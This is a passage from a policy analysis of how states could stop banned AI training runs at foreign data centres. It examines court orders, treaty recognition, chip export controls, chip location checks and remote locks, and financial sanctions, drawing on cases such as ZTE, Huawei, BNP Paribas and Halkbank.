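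Seizing the *Wise Honest*, one of North Korea's largest cargo ships, took longer. Indonesia detained it in April 2018 with a load of North Korean coal. In July, a New York judge issued a seizure warrant on the ground that the ship's operators had paid for its upkeep in dollars through American banks. In May 2019, about ten months after the warrant, the United States announced that it had taken the ship, and a court ordered its forfeiture that October.

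These periods would be very long for a training run.

| Period | Length | Operations an example site could perform |
|---|---|---|
| US warrant for the *Amadea* to seizure in Fiji | About 3 weeks | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Suspension of X in Brazil | 39 days | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| US warrant for the *Amadea* to its departure from Fiji | 55 days | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| US warrant for the *Wise Honest* to US possession | About 10 months | 5 × 10²⁶ |

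Even in the shortest of these periods, an example site would exceed MIRI's limit about 40 times over. The later appeals would matter less if the police switched off the chips when they first took control. In Fiji, the yacht was already confined to port while the lawyers argued.

Indonesia acted quickest because it did not wait for the United States. It detained the *Wise Honest* more than three months before the United States obtained its warrant, and later convicted the captain under Indonesian shipping law. The UN Security Council had also banned North Korean coal exports in 2017, so the ship's coal was illegal well beyond the United States. No similar ban makes an AI training run illegal in most of the world.

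### When two countries give opposite orders

One country may order a company to do something that another country forbids. Microsoft faced that possibility when American prosecutors demanded emails it stored in Dublin. Ireland told the American courts it would consider a request for mutual legal assistance, but the prosecutors wanted Microsoft to fetch the emails itself. The dispute lasted more than four years, until Congress passed the CLOUD Act.

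The Act gives a provider 14 days to object to a disclosure order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and complying could break the law of a country that has a special agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The judge then weighs the interests of both countries. A similar procedure for shutdown orders would need a deadline of hours.

Where the CLOUD Act's exception does not apply, a company can still tell an American judge that foreign law forbids it to comply. The judge may then be more lenient but does not have to excuse the company. The decision depends largely on how severely the other country would punish the company, whether the company tried in good faith to satisfy both sides, and what each country has at stake.

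American courts have differed on whether Chinese law excuses a Chinese company from obeying American law. In 2019 an appeals court in Washington upheld penalties of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had withheld records from an investigation into North Korea's finances, although the banks said Chinese law required the request to go through the Chinese government. But in 2021 an appeals court in New York threw out a $147 million judgment against Chinese makers of vitamin C, because Chinese law had required them to fix their prices. If Beijing formally ordered a company to keep a training run going, the company could cite the vitamin C case in its defence.

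Courts sometimes try to stop a party from enforcing a foreign judgment in other countries. In 2020, Google closed the account of Tsargrad, a Russian media company, to comply with American sanctions. Tsargrad sued in Russia, although Google's terms of service required such disputes to be heard in California. A Russian court ordered Google to restore the account and imposed a penalty that kept compounding until it passed 20 decillion dollars, a two followed by 34 zeros. Tsargrad then tried to enforce the judgment in nine other countries.

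In March 2025 Judge Davila, who had also ruled on the Equustek order, barred Tsargrad from enforcing the judgment anywhere except in Russia. Buxbaum (2025), in *U.S. Court Issues Worldwide Anti-Enforcement Injunction*, explains that such an order prevents other countries from applying their own rules on foreign judgments. Davila thought the excessive penalty and Tsargrad's aggressive tactics outweighed that concern. Nobody knows whether courts elsewhere would respect his order if Tsargrad ignored it. According to Law360's *Italian Engineer Wins Order Blocking 'Vexatious' Russian Case*, an Italian engineering company has since won a broader order, which bars a subsidiary of the fertiliser company Eurochem from enforcing a $1.19 billion judgment even in Russia.

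A data centre operator could ask for similar protection against a foreign shutdown order. But Davila relied on Google's contract with Tsargrad, and a government enforcing a ban would not have agreed to the operator's terms of service. The Russian judgment is also a reason to be careful with worldwide orders. If a Canadian court can tell an American company what to do everywhere, so can a Russian court, and its reasons may have nothing to do with safety.

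### The two Malaysian sites

A US court has a good chance of stopping a run at the second site if American law bans it. The operator's parent company has its managers and much of its property in the United States, so a judge could have the order delivered the same day and punish disobedience at once. If the parent's engineers can control the machines from the United States, they could comply within hours. As in *Equustek*, they would not have to act anywhere else.

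The main risk is a conflicting order from a Malaysian court. The American judge could make this less likely by stopping only the illegal job. The order could also let the operator return to court within hours if it had evidence that Malaysian law forbade it to comply. The Canadian courts gave Google a similar opportunity.

At the third site, an American judge might have no power over the operator. Since 2014 the US Supreme Court has generally let people sue a company over its conduct anywhere in the world only in places where the company is "at home", usually where it is registered or has its headquarters. In other places, the claim must relate to the company's activities there. A Chinese-owned company training a model in Malaysia could fall outside both rules, even if it sold other services in the United States.

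Congress could probably widen that power. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets American victims of terrorist attacks abroad sue the Palestine Liberation Organization in federal court, and held that the Constitution limits federal jurisdiction less strictly than state jurisdiction. A federal AI ban might therefore cover foreign operators that use American chips. But a company with no American assets or customers could still ignore a judgment, as Kyodo did. Delivering court papers to its parent in China through official channels could also take months.

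Malaysia's help therefore matters much more at the third site. American investigators would probably get a faster result by passing their evidence to the Malaysian police than by sending a formal request for seizure. The police could then open their own case, as Indonesia did with the *Wise Honest*, but only if Malaysia had made the training run an offence.

### A treaty duty to recognise shutdown orders

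A treaty could oblige each member to carry out another member's shutdown order as if its own court had made it. The European Union already has a similar rule for orders to freeze property in criminal cases. Under a regulation in force since 2020, a French judge can send Spain a standard certificate for a freezing order, and a Spanish court must normally carry out the order without re-examining the case. For 32 categories of serious crime, the Spanish court does not check whether the conduct is also a crime in Spain. If someone is about to move or destroy the property, Spain has 48 hours to decide whether to carry out the order and another 48 to do so.

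With such a duty, an American order could take effect at either Malaysian site in days instead of months. Malaysia could no longer object that it does not enforce foreign public law, or that its own law allows the training run. The treaty could also bar customers from suing an operator that obeyed the order, which would remove most of the conflicts between courts.

The European deadlines would still be too slow. In four days an example site could perform 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly seven times MIRI's limit. The treaty would have to require the local authority to stop the training within hours and hear objections afterwards. Judges could then allow the run to restart if the order was forged, named the wrong site or was clearly based on a mistake.

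In many countries, including Malaysia and often the United States, judges cannot apply a treaty until the legislature has passed a law to carry it out, so signing the treaty would not be enough. In 2004 the International Court of Justice told the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans because police had not informed them of their right to contact their consulate. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that American courts did not have to obey, since Congress had passed no law requiring it. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August.

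Members would also have to agree on who pays for mistakes. Malaysia would be closing a site with $1.6 billion of chips on evidence its own judges had not yet examined, and it would probably want the country that asked for the shutdown to cover the loss.

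## Cutting off chips and computing services

Export controls target a data centre's suppliers. The US government cannot send officers to the third example site, but it can forbid Nvidia to sell chips to it, and Nvidia has strong reasons to obey. This requires no foreign judge's agreement and no lawsuit against the operator. The main weakness is that a data centre can keep using the chips it already has.

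### How an export rule reaches a foreign building

American export rules still apply to a controlled item after its first sale. A company may need a licence to ship AI chips from the United States, depending on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. A Malaysian dealer may also need one to send the chips on to Thailand or pass them to another company inside Malaysia. BIS, the US export-control agency, can attach conditions to a licence, such as limits on who may use the chips.

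End-use controls, which restrict a product according to its intended use, suit a dual-use technology such as AI chips. They usually depend on what the supplier knows. American export law treats awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable as knowledge, so a supplier cannot safely ignore obvious warning signs.

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to them. It covers a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology or software, or if the factory relies on equipment made with American technology. Almost every advanced chip factory has such equipment. A chip designed in Shanghai and made in Taiwan may therefore need an American licence before it leaves the factory.

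The AI chip version of the rule applies to chips going to any country. BIS kept that worldwide reach in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. At the same time, BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan for worldwide chip licensing that nobody had enforced.

These powers are effective because Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are hard to replace. ASML is Dutch, but a subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its most advanced machines, and the Dutch government has never licensed the sale of those machines to China. Washington still needs its allies' cooperation for some restrictions. In *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, Tang (2026) mentions Senate proposals to make the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on chipmaking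 equipment.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent the use of advanced American chips abroad without a licence, although they needed one to acquire the chips anywhere in the world. Advisory opinions from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2009 and 2014 had left rented computing power, like remote use of software, outside its controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example, as long as a non-Chinese company owned them.

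The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes part of that gap with a new rule. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are for a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. BIS considers applications case by case.

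The requirement applies to shipping or transferring the chips, so BIS did not have to declare that renting a computer is an export. Whether renting counts as an export was one of the main legal doubts about the order against Fable 5.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The threshold is therefore about 758 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days.

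A Chinese developer could rent slightly less than the threshold and exceed MIRI's limit nine times a year without anyone needing a licence. The rule hinders very large runs more, since 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers might also divide their work among several providers. The rule adds together the computing at "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one site. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might add them together, and whether to separate their Chinese customers' computing from that of other customers. Unconnected sites would be less useful for a single large run.

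The rule can also apply to chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought chips to serve local banks and later wanted to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. It would need a licence to do so, even if another company had imported the chips. It also could not rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American parts.

Recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt. They can run on the same chips as a large language model, so an official would need evidence from inside the site to show that an operator had claimed the exemption falsely.

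A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they accept monthly reporting, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The effect on the four example sites varies widely.

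| Site | Buying new chips | Using chips already installed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. US company in the US | No export, so no licence | Outside the rule |
| 2. US company in Malaysia | Exempt with monthly reports, unless the chips are for large Chinese customers | Licence needed before renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies |
| 3. Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Licence needed, as before | Licence needed within 90 days, or BIS may restrict future supplies |
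| 4. Chinese state in China | Licence needed, and the US bans sales of its most advanced chips | Little practical effect |

Unlike a global ban, the rule leaves American companies free to train models of any size at the first two sites.

### What BIS can do after 90 days

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or they will "face future export restrictions". BIS could then stop suppliers from sending them new chips and spare parts, and anyone who broke the restrictions could face penalties. But BIS would have no right to enter a Malaysian building, cut its power or give orders to the Malaysian police.

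Losing access to Nvidia's next chips is a serious threat to an operator that wants to stay in business, but it matters much less to one that only needs its existing chips for one more training run. During the 90 days alone, an example site could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, 150 times MIRI's limit.

BIS's May 2026 guidance let bona fide operators keep running, but under the November rule, those with large Chinese customers must ask BIS for permission to continue, and it may refuse.

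The deadline may also lead to legal disputes. Morrison Foerster calls several of the agency's assertions about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal "contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice could argue that it broke no rule when it signed its contracts.

BIS can also put pressure on the host country. In the rule, it warns that governments tolerating evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a worse status in the American export system. Malaysia could therefore lose supplies for all its data centres for failing to act against a few.

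### The first effects in Malaysia and China

Malaysia responded within days, advising data centre operators on 24 November not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on an American trade blacklist, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The best known is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms* adds that two of the seven, MSFusion and Speedmatrix, are Malaysian, and that the blacklist bars all seven from buying advanced chips.

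Speedmatrix reportedly operated Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor for the Chinese technology company Alibaba (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). This arrangement is close to the third example site, except that the operator of the example site is itself Chinese-owned. If the landlord of such a site followed the advice and ended the lease, the chips would lose their power and cooling. An American trade rule would then have closed a foreign data centre through a local company's decision. But the advice is only a recommendation, and the chips could be moved to another building.

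Malaysia has a lot to lose by refusing to help. It attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. But helping is also expensive, because some projects depend on Chinese customers (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the time between its major model releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its rival Z.AI may have to delay GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, until 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They also reflect American companies' efforts to stop distillation, so the chip rule accounts for only part of the delay.

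Even if the forecasts are right, the rule would slow these companies down without stopping them, because better algorithms can make up for some of the missing chips. On 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says can match models about three to four times its size thanks to a better design.

Data centres that lose customers can rent their chips to others. Asian data centres have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7 per cent in the weeks after the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. A large fall in Chinese demand would be expected to lower the price, though other things may have affected it. Under a global ban, the new customers would need checking too.

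### Toshiba, ZTE and Huawei

Earlier controls had very different results depending on how much the target still needed from its suppliers.

In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. A shipyard in Leningrad could use the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. The sales broke the rules of CoCom, a group of Western countries and Japan that coordinated controls on exports to communist states. The sellers had disguised the machines as a simpler model, and the deal became known only after a whistleblower from a trading company contacted CoCom in 1985.

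A Japanese court gave two Toshiba Machine employees suspended sentences and fined the company 2 million yen. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. It also stopped the US government from buying most products from Toshiba, Toshiba Machine's parent company. These penalties probably made other exporters more careful, but the milling machines stayed in Leningrad.

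The Chinese telecommunications company ZTE was much more vulnerable because it needed a constant supply of American parts. Its phones relied on Qualcomm's chips and Google's software. In 2017 ZTE admitted illegally sending American equipment to Iran and agreed to discipline the employees responsible. BIS later found that ZTE had lied about doing so, and on 15 April 2018 it banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. On 9 May, 24 days into the ban, ZTE announced that its main business had stopped.

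President Trump then offered to help ZTE as part of his dealings with China. In June the company agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and pay for American-chosen compliance monitors. BIS lifted the ban in July. The case is probably the best evidence that a supply ban can quickly stop a large foreign company, but ZTE was a manufacturer that used up parts every day, whereas a data centre uses its chips for years. In 24 days an example site could exceed MIRI's limit about 40 times over.

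Huawei, a larger Chinese company, had more time to prepare. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in May 2019 and a year later extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs. TSMC stopped supplying it in September 2020, but by then Huawei had built up large stocks of chips. Its revenue still fell by 29 per cent in 2021, and it had to sell its cheaper phone brand, Honor.

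In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. By 2024 Huawei's revenue was almost back to its 2020 level, and the company had become China's leading designer of AI chips. It had large reserves, its own chip designers and the Chinese government's support, advantages that a small data centre operator in Malaysia may not have. Huawei also benefited from four months' notice of the 2020 restrictions. The 90 days in the November 2026 rule likewise give operators time to stock up on spare parts, although new chips for large Chinese customers already need a licence.

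### Smuggling and the people who police it

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken to China. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024 alone, with a central estimate of 140,000, which would be enough for almost three example sites. Scher and colleagues' estimate of the total also has a very wide range.

Even the low estimates matter under a strict ban, because 758 H100s could reach MIRI's limit in 39 days. They would fit in 95 servers weighing about 12 tonnes, roughly one lorry-load. Smugglers generally rely on front companies, false paperwork and routes through third countries, so customs officers may see nothing unusual about any one shipment.

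The Megaspeed investigation shows how slowly the authorities can move. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents visited its sites with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to a government statement that Tang reported. Singapore is investigating whether someone falsely declared the destination of servers that went to Malaysia. Malaysia is checking whether anyone re-exported chips.

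Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid damaging relations with China. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), wrote the remote-access rule that BIS issued that month, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A ban that depended on BIS would be vulnerable to delay, because a president can tell the agency to wait.

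BIS also has few people to do the work. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Congress gave it about $235 million for 2026, an increase of almost a quarter, but the chips in one example site cost nearly seven times that. The agency therefore relies heavily on Nvidia, server companies and data centres to check their own customers, and these companies make money from the sales they are supposed to refuse.

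Prosecutors have brought larger cases in 2026, including the $300 million smuggling case against Greg Lui. More arrests could mean that enforcement has improved or that smuggling has grown. It is hard to tell which without a reliable count of chips in China.

### The danger of creating a rival supplier

The most common objection to export controls is that they encourage China to make its own chips, and that once it can make enough, the United States will have nothing left to cut off. Huawei's recovery supports this view, as does a December 2025 Reuters report that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the machine that only ASML sells and aimed to produce working chips by 2028.

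Supporters reply that China began its drive for self-sufficiency long before the controls took effect. It created a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad American controls on AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates those controls to 7 October 2022. Supporters also argue that controls on chipmaking machines hold China back more than demand for Chinese chips helps it.

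China's output is growing, but from a low level. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an incentive to give a low number, since it would suggest that his agency's controls were working. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each has roughly 0.8 times the capacity of an H100, so the total would be about 470,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but enough for nine example sites.

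Some of Huawei's earlier supply came from Taiwan despite the controls. In 2024 investigators found a part made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI chips, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million such parts through other companies. Chip factories must now presume that certain advanced designs are for restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule leaves designers in China and several other countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

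The Trump administration has partly accepted the objection and allowed some sales so that Chinese customers keep using American technology. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption against exporting certain chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, with case-by-case review. Conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to half the volume sold for use in the United States and require buyers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

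This policy makes some sense in a commercial competition, but it is risky as preparation for a ban. China's dependence would give the United States influence only over future deliveries, and every chip already delivered could help with a banned run. If China joined the ban, the problem would be easier to solve, because both governments could restrict their own manufacturers. If it stayed out, tighter controls would probably gain several years, depending on how fast Chinese production grew.

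### Why installed chips keep working

An ordinary Nvidia chip does not need permission from Nvidia each time it runs. If the company stopped providing software updates and repairs, a competent operator could keep using the old software and take parts from broken servers.

Chips fail too slowly for failures alone to enforce a ban. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips and recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 9 per cent a year. After a year, an example site that lost chips at that rate and could not replace them would need about 15 hours to reach MIRI's limit, instead of 14.

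A supply ban does more damage the longer it lasts. Competitors would buy faster chips that use less electricity for the same work, and the operator would gradually lose customers. That may be reason enough for a commercial operator to obey, but a government that wanted a dangerous model for its army could accept the higher cost.

### Location checks and remote locks

Governments could have more control over future chips if manufacturers built controls into them. The simplest proposal is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time the reply takes sets a maximum distance to the chip. A smuggler could delay the reply but couldn't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. A reply from a chip in Johor should reach a server in nearby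 Singapore within a few milliseconds. If someone had moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional software of this kind, and Tang mentions a Senate proposal for the Commerce Department to track AI chips. Regular checks would have made it much harder to fool inspectors with dummy servers, because an empty box has no key and cannot reply. But a location check shows only where a chip is, so it would not reveal that a chip in a declared Malaysian data centre was training a banned model.

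A remote lock would go further. In one design, the chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence, which a regulator or manufacturer has to renew. Officials could then shut down a site without entering it by not renewing its licences. The licences would have to be short, because an example site with day-long licences could reach MIRI's limit before they ran out. But with such short licences, a fault at the licensing server could stop hospitals' and banks' computers within hours.

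Similar controls may already exist for the machines that make chips. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable ASML's most advanced machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. That would halt the production of new chips, but existing chips would keep running.

Nvidia opposes remote locks, arguing in August 2025 that a built-in "kill switch" would give hackers and hostile governments a way to attack important systems. Foreign customers have a similar worry. Days earlier, Chinese officials had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden controls, which Nvidia denied. A lock that only the US government could operate would give other countries another reason to buy from Huawei.

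The lock would also not cover most of today's computing power, unless engineers could add it to chips already in use. Someone with enough time and skill might remove it, unless it had tamper protection like that of Scher and Thiergart's secure device.

If the United States and China both joined a ban, they could share control of the lock. Its designers would have to choose whether one government could stop a data centre alone or would need the other's agreement. Requiring both to agree would prevent either from using the lock as an economic weapon, but it would also let each protect its own banned training run by refusing to approve a shutdown.

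## Using sanctions, fines and frozen assets

A data centre that already has its chips still needs money for electricity, staff and repairs. Financial sanctions are meant to cut off that money. The state imposing them forbids its own banks and companies to deal with the target, then threatens to penalise foreigners who continue to do so. It can do this without entering the site or winning a case abroad. The United States can do this more effectively than other countries because so much of the world's trade uses dollars.

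### How a listing works

To sanction a foreign operator, the US president would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 and declare an emergency over dangerous AI training abroad. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) would then add the operator to its public list of sanctioned parties. No judge has to approve a listing, and the operator usually gets no warning. It can ask OFAC to reconsider or sue in an American court, but it normally stays on the list in the meantime.

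An OFAC listing freezes the target's assets in the United States and forbids Americans to do business with it. CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* describes these effects for five Chinese refineries listed for handling Iranian oil. The target still owns the money in a frozen account but cannot use it without OFAC's permission. The freeze also covers any company in which listed parties own at least half the shares.

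The target also loses the use of dollars almost everywhere. When a Malaysian company pays a Japanese supplier in dollars, the money usually passes through accounts that their banks hold in New York. If either company is on the list, the American bank handling the payment must stop it. A payment in Malaysian ringgit or Chinese yuan does not have to pass through New York.

Secondary sanctions penalise foreigners for dealing with the target even when the transaction involves no Americans or dollars. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can put a foreign bank on its sanctions list or make American banks close the accounts it holds with them, and few international banks would risk that to keep one customer.

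Even the threat of a sanction can make banks turn customers away. In 2005 the US Treasury proposed cutting off Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau that held about $25 million for North Korean customers, from the US financial system. Depositors withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within days, and the Macau authorities took control of the bank and froze the North Korean money. Banks elsewhere then began to refuse North Korean business.

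### Sanctions against the third example site

The Chinese owner of the third example site, in Malaysia, may have few assets in the United States to freeze, so most of the pressure would have to come from secondary sanctions on the companies it deals with.

| Who deals with the site | What the operator would lose | How they would probably respond |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian bank | Accounts for wages and bills | Close the accounts, because the bank needs dollars |
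| Insurer | Cover against fire and breakdown | Cancel the policy, though the chips would keep running |
| Cloud customers | Up to $2.4 million a day in rent | Move to another provider |
| Electricity company | About 50 megawatts of power | Wait for instructions from the Malaysian government |

The electricity company has the most direct control over the site but is the hardest to threaten. Tenaga Nasional, which supplies most of the Malay Peninsula, has borrowed in dollars, so US sanctions would hurt it badly. But the sanctions would also endanger the power supply of millions of people, and Malaysia would probably not believe that Washington would impose them. The United States would do better to ask the Malaysian government to have the site disconnected.

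Losing cloud customers would ruin a company that rents out its chips, but an operator training its own model may have no such customers. It also needs little cash to finish a training run. At $100 a megawatt-hour, the electricity for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $70,000, and for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about $7 million. The owner could pay either bill in advance.

OFAC often gives companies about a month to end their dealings with a newly listed party. By then, an example site could have finished a banned run. OFAC could refuse this grace period for a data centre, but banks and suppliers would still need time to check their contracts.

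Sanctions have been more successful when a company had time to negotiate and a business to save. In April 2018 OFAC listed Rusal, a Russian aluminium producer, because the billionaire Oleg Deripaska controlled it. Rusal's shares lost half their value in a day. OFAC postponed the deadline for ending business with Rusal several times, partly because the listing had disrupted the world's aluminium supply. It removed the company from the list in January 2019, after Deripaska had given up control.

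### BNP Paribas

The French bank BNP Paribas received the largest penalty for breaking American sanctions. In 2014 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate the 1977 Act and the older Trading with the Enemy Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, the bank had moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban customers under sanctions.

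Those transfers gave American prosecutors jurisdiction. The bank knew that openly labelled payments would not get through New York, so it removed customers' names and sent money through a chain of "satellite banks". One of its Iranian customers used a Dubai oil company as a front.

BNP Paribas paid $8.97 billion in penalties, slightly more than it had moved for sanctioned clients. New York's financial regulator also made it part with 13 employees and suspended dollar clearing for a year in the business lines involved. The regulator may have chosen a partial ban because a complete ban on dollar payments could have brought down one of the world's largest banks.

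The fine probably made other banks much more cautious, and it would give a Malaysian bank handling dollars for the third example site good reason to be careful. But it came nine years after a BNP Paribas compliance officer had warned that the satellite banks were evading the embargo on Sudan, and long after the customers had received their money.

### Halkbank

By contrast, the US Department of Justice moved to drop its case against Halkbank, the Turkish state-owned bank. *US Department of Justice formally moves to drop Halkbank case* (Cohen and Ward, 2026) reports that prosecutors had accused the bank of secretly transferring $20 billion of restricted Iranian funds. They alleged that it converted oil revenue into gold and invented food shipments to justify payments. The charges included bank fraud and money laundering, and prosecutors again relied on payments that had passed through American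 banks.

Halkbank pleaded not guilty and claimed immunity. It lost in the Supreme Court in 2023. An appeals court then also rejected its claim under older rules of immunity (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). In October 2025 the Supreme Court let the appeals court's ruling stand, so the trial could go ahead.

In March 2026, before any trial, the Justice Department agreed to drop the case against Halkbank if the bank stayed out of transactions that benefit Iran and let a monitor review its compliance. The bank paid nothing and admitted no crime. Banking Dive reports that the department cited Turkey's help in negotiating the October 2025 ceasefire in Gaza and the release of hostages. Judge Richard Berman questioned the agreement at a hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Deal With Halkbank Questioned by Judge, Terror Victim Group* (2026). He approved the dismissal on 17 June after a 90-day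 review found no violations, according to the bank's announcement, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *US court dismisses case against Türkiye's Halkbank*.

The immunity rulings would help prosecutors charge a state-owned company that routed payments for a banned data centre through New York. But a government can drop such a case in exchange for something it wants more. If China owned the company, the US government would have many other issues to negotiate with Beijing.

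### How often sanctions change behaviour

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, examined 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador in 2000. They split some cases by goal or period, which gave them 204 results. They rated each result from 1 to 4 both for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and for how much the sanctions had contributed. They counted a result as a success if the two ratings multiplied to 9 or more.

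By that test sanctions succeeded 34 per cent of the time. The rate depended strongly on the goal.

| Goal | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Changing or democratising a government | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military potential | 9 | 29 | 31% |
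| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All goals | 70 | 204 | 34% |

A score of 9 is not a high standard, since Hufbauer and colleagues assign it when sanctions contributed modestly to a goal that the sanctioning state partly achieved.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 cases that an earlier edition of the study had counted as successes, out of 115 in total. He accepted only five, or about 4 per cent of all cases. He concluded that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the other 35. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were too unclear to judge.

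Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "success". Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could achieve a political goal without force, whereas Hufbauer and colleagues gave them credit for helping to achieve it. Pape also left out trade disputes and attempts to weaken an enemy's military production. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, defended their approach, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that optimists and sceptics both cite the 34 per cent figure.

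The higher rate is more relevant to a government that would combine sanctions with export controls and diplomacy. Pape's count is a better guide to whether sanctions alone could close a foreign state's data centre.

Newer data has not raised the success rate of sanctions. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) puts it at about 30 per cent, citing a database published by Felbermayr and colleagues in 2020. Other researchers have recorded threats as well as sanctions, and found that many disputes end at the threat stage, often with larger concessions. A target that expects to give in has good reason to do so before it loses any money. Lists of imposed sanctions therefore contain an unusually large share of stubborn targets, and understate what the threat of sanctions can achieve.

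### Which results apply to a data centre

Persuading Malaysia to close one foreign-owned site looks most like a modest policy change. Sanctions aimed at such changes succeeded in half of the cases where the sanctioning country and its target had been on cordial terms, but in only 13 per cent of cases where they had been hostile.

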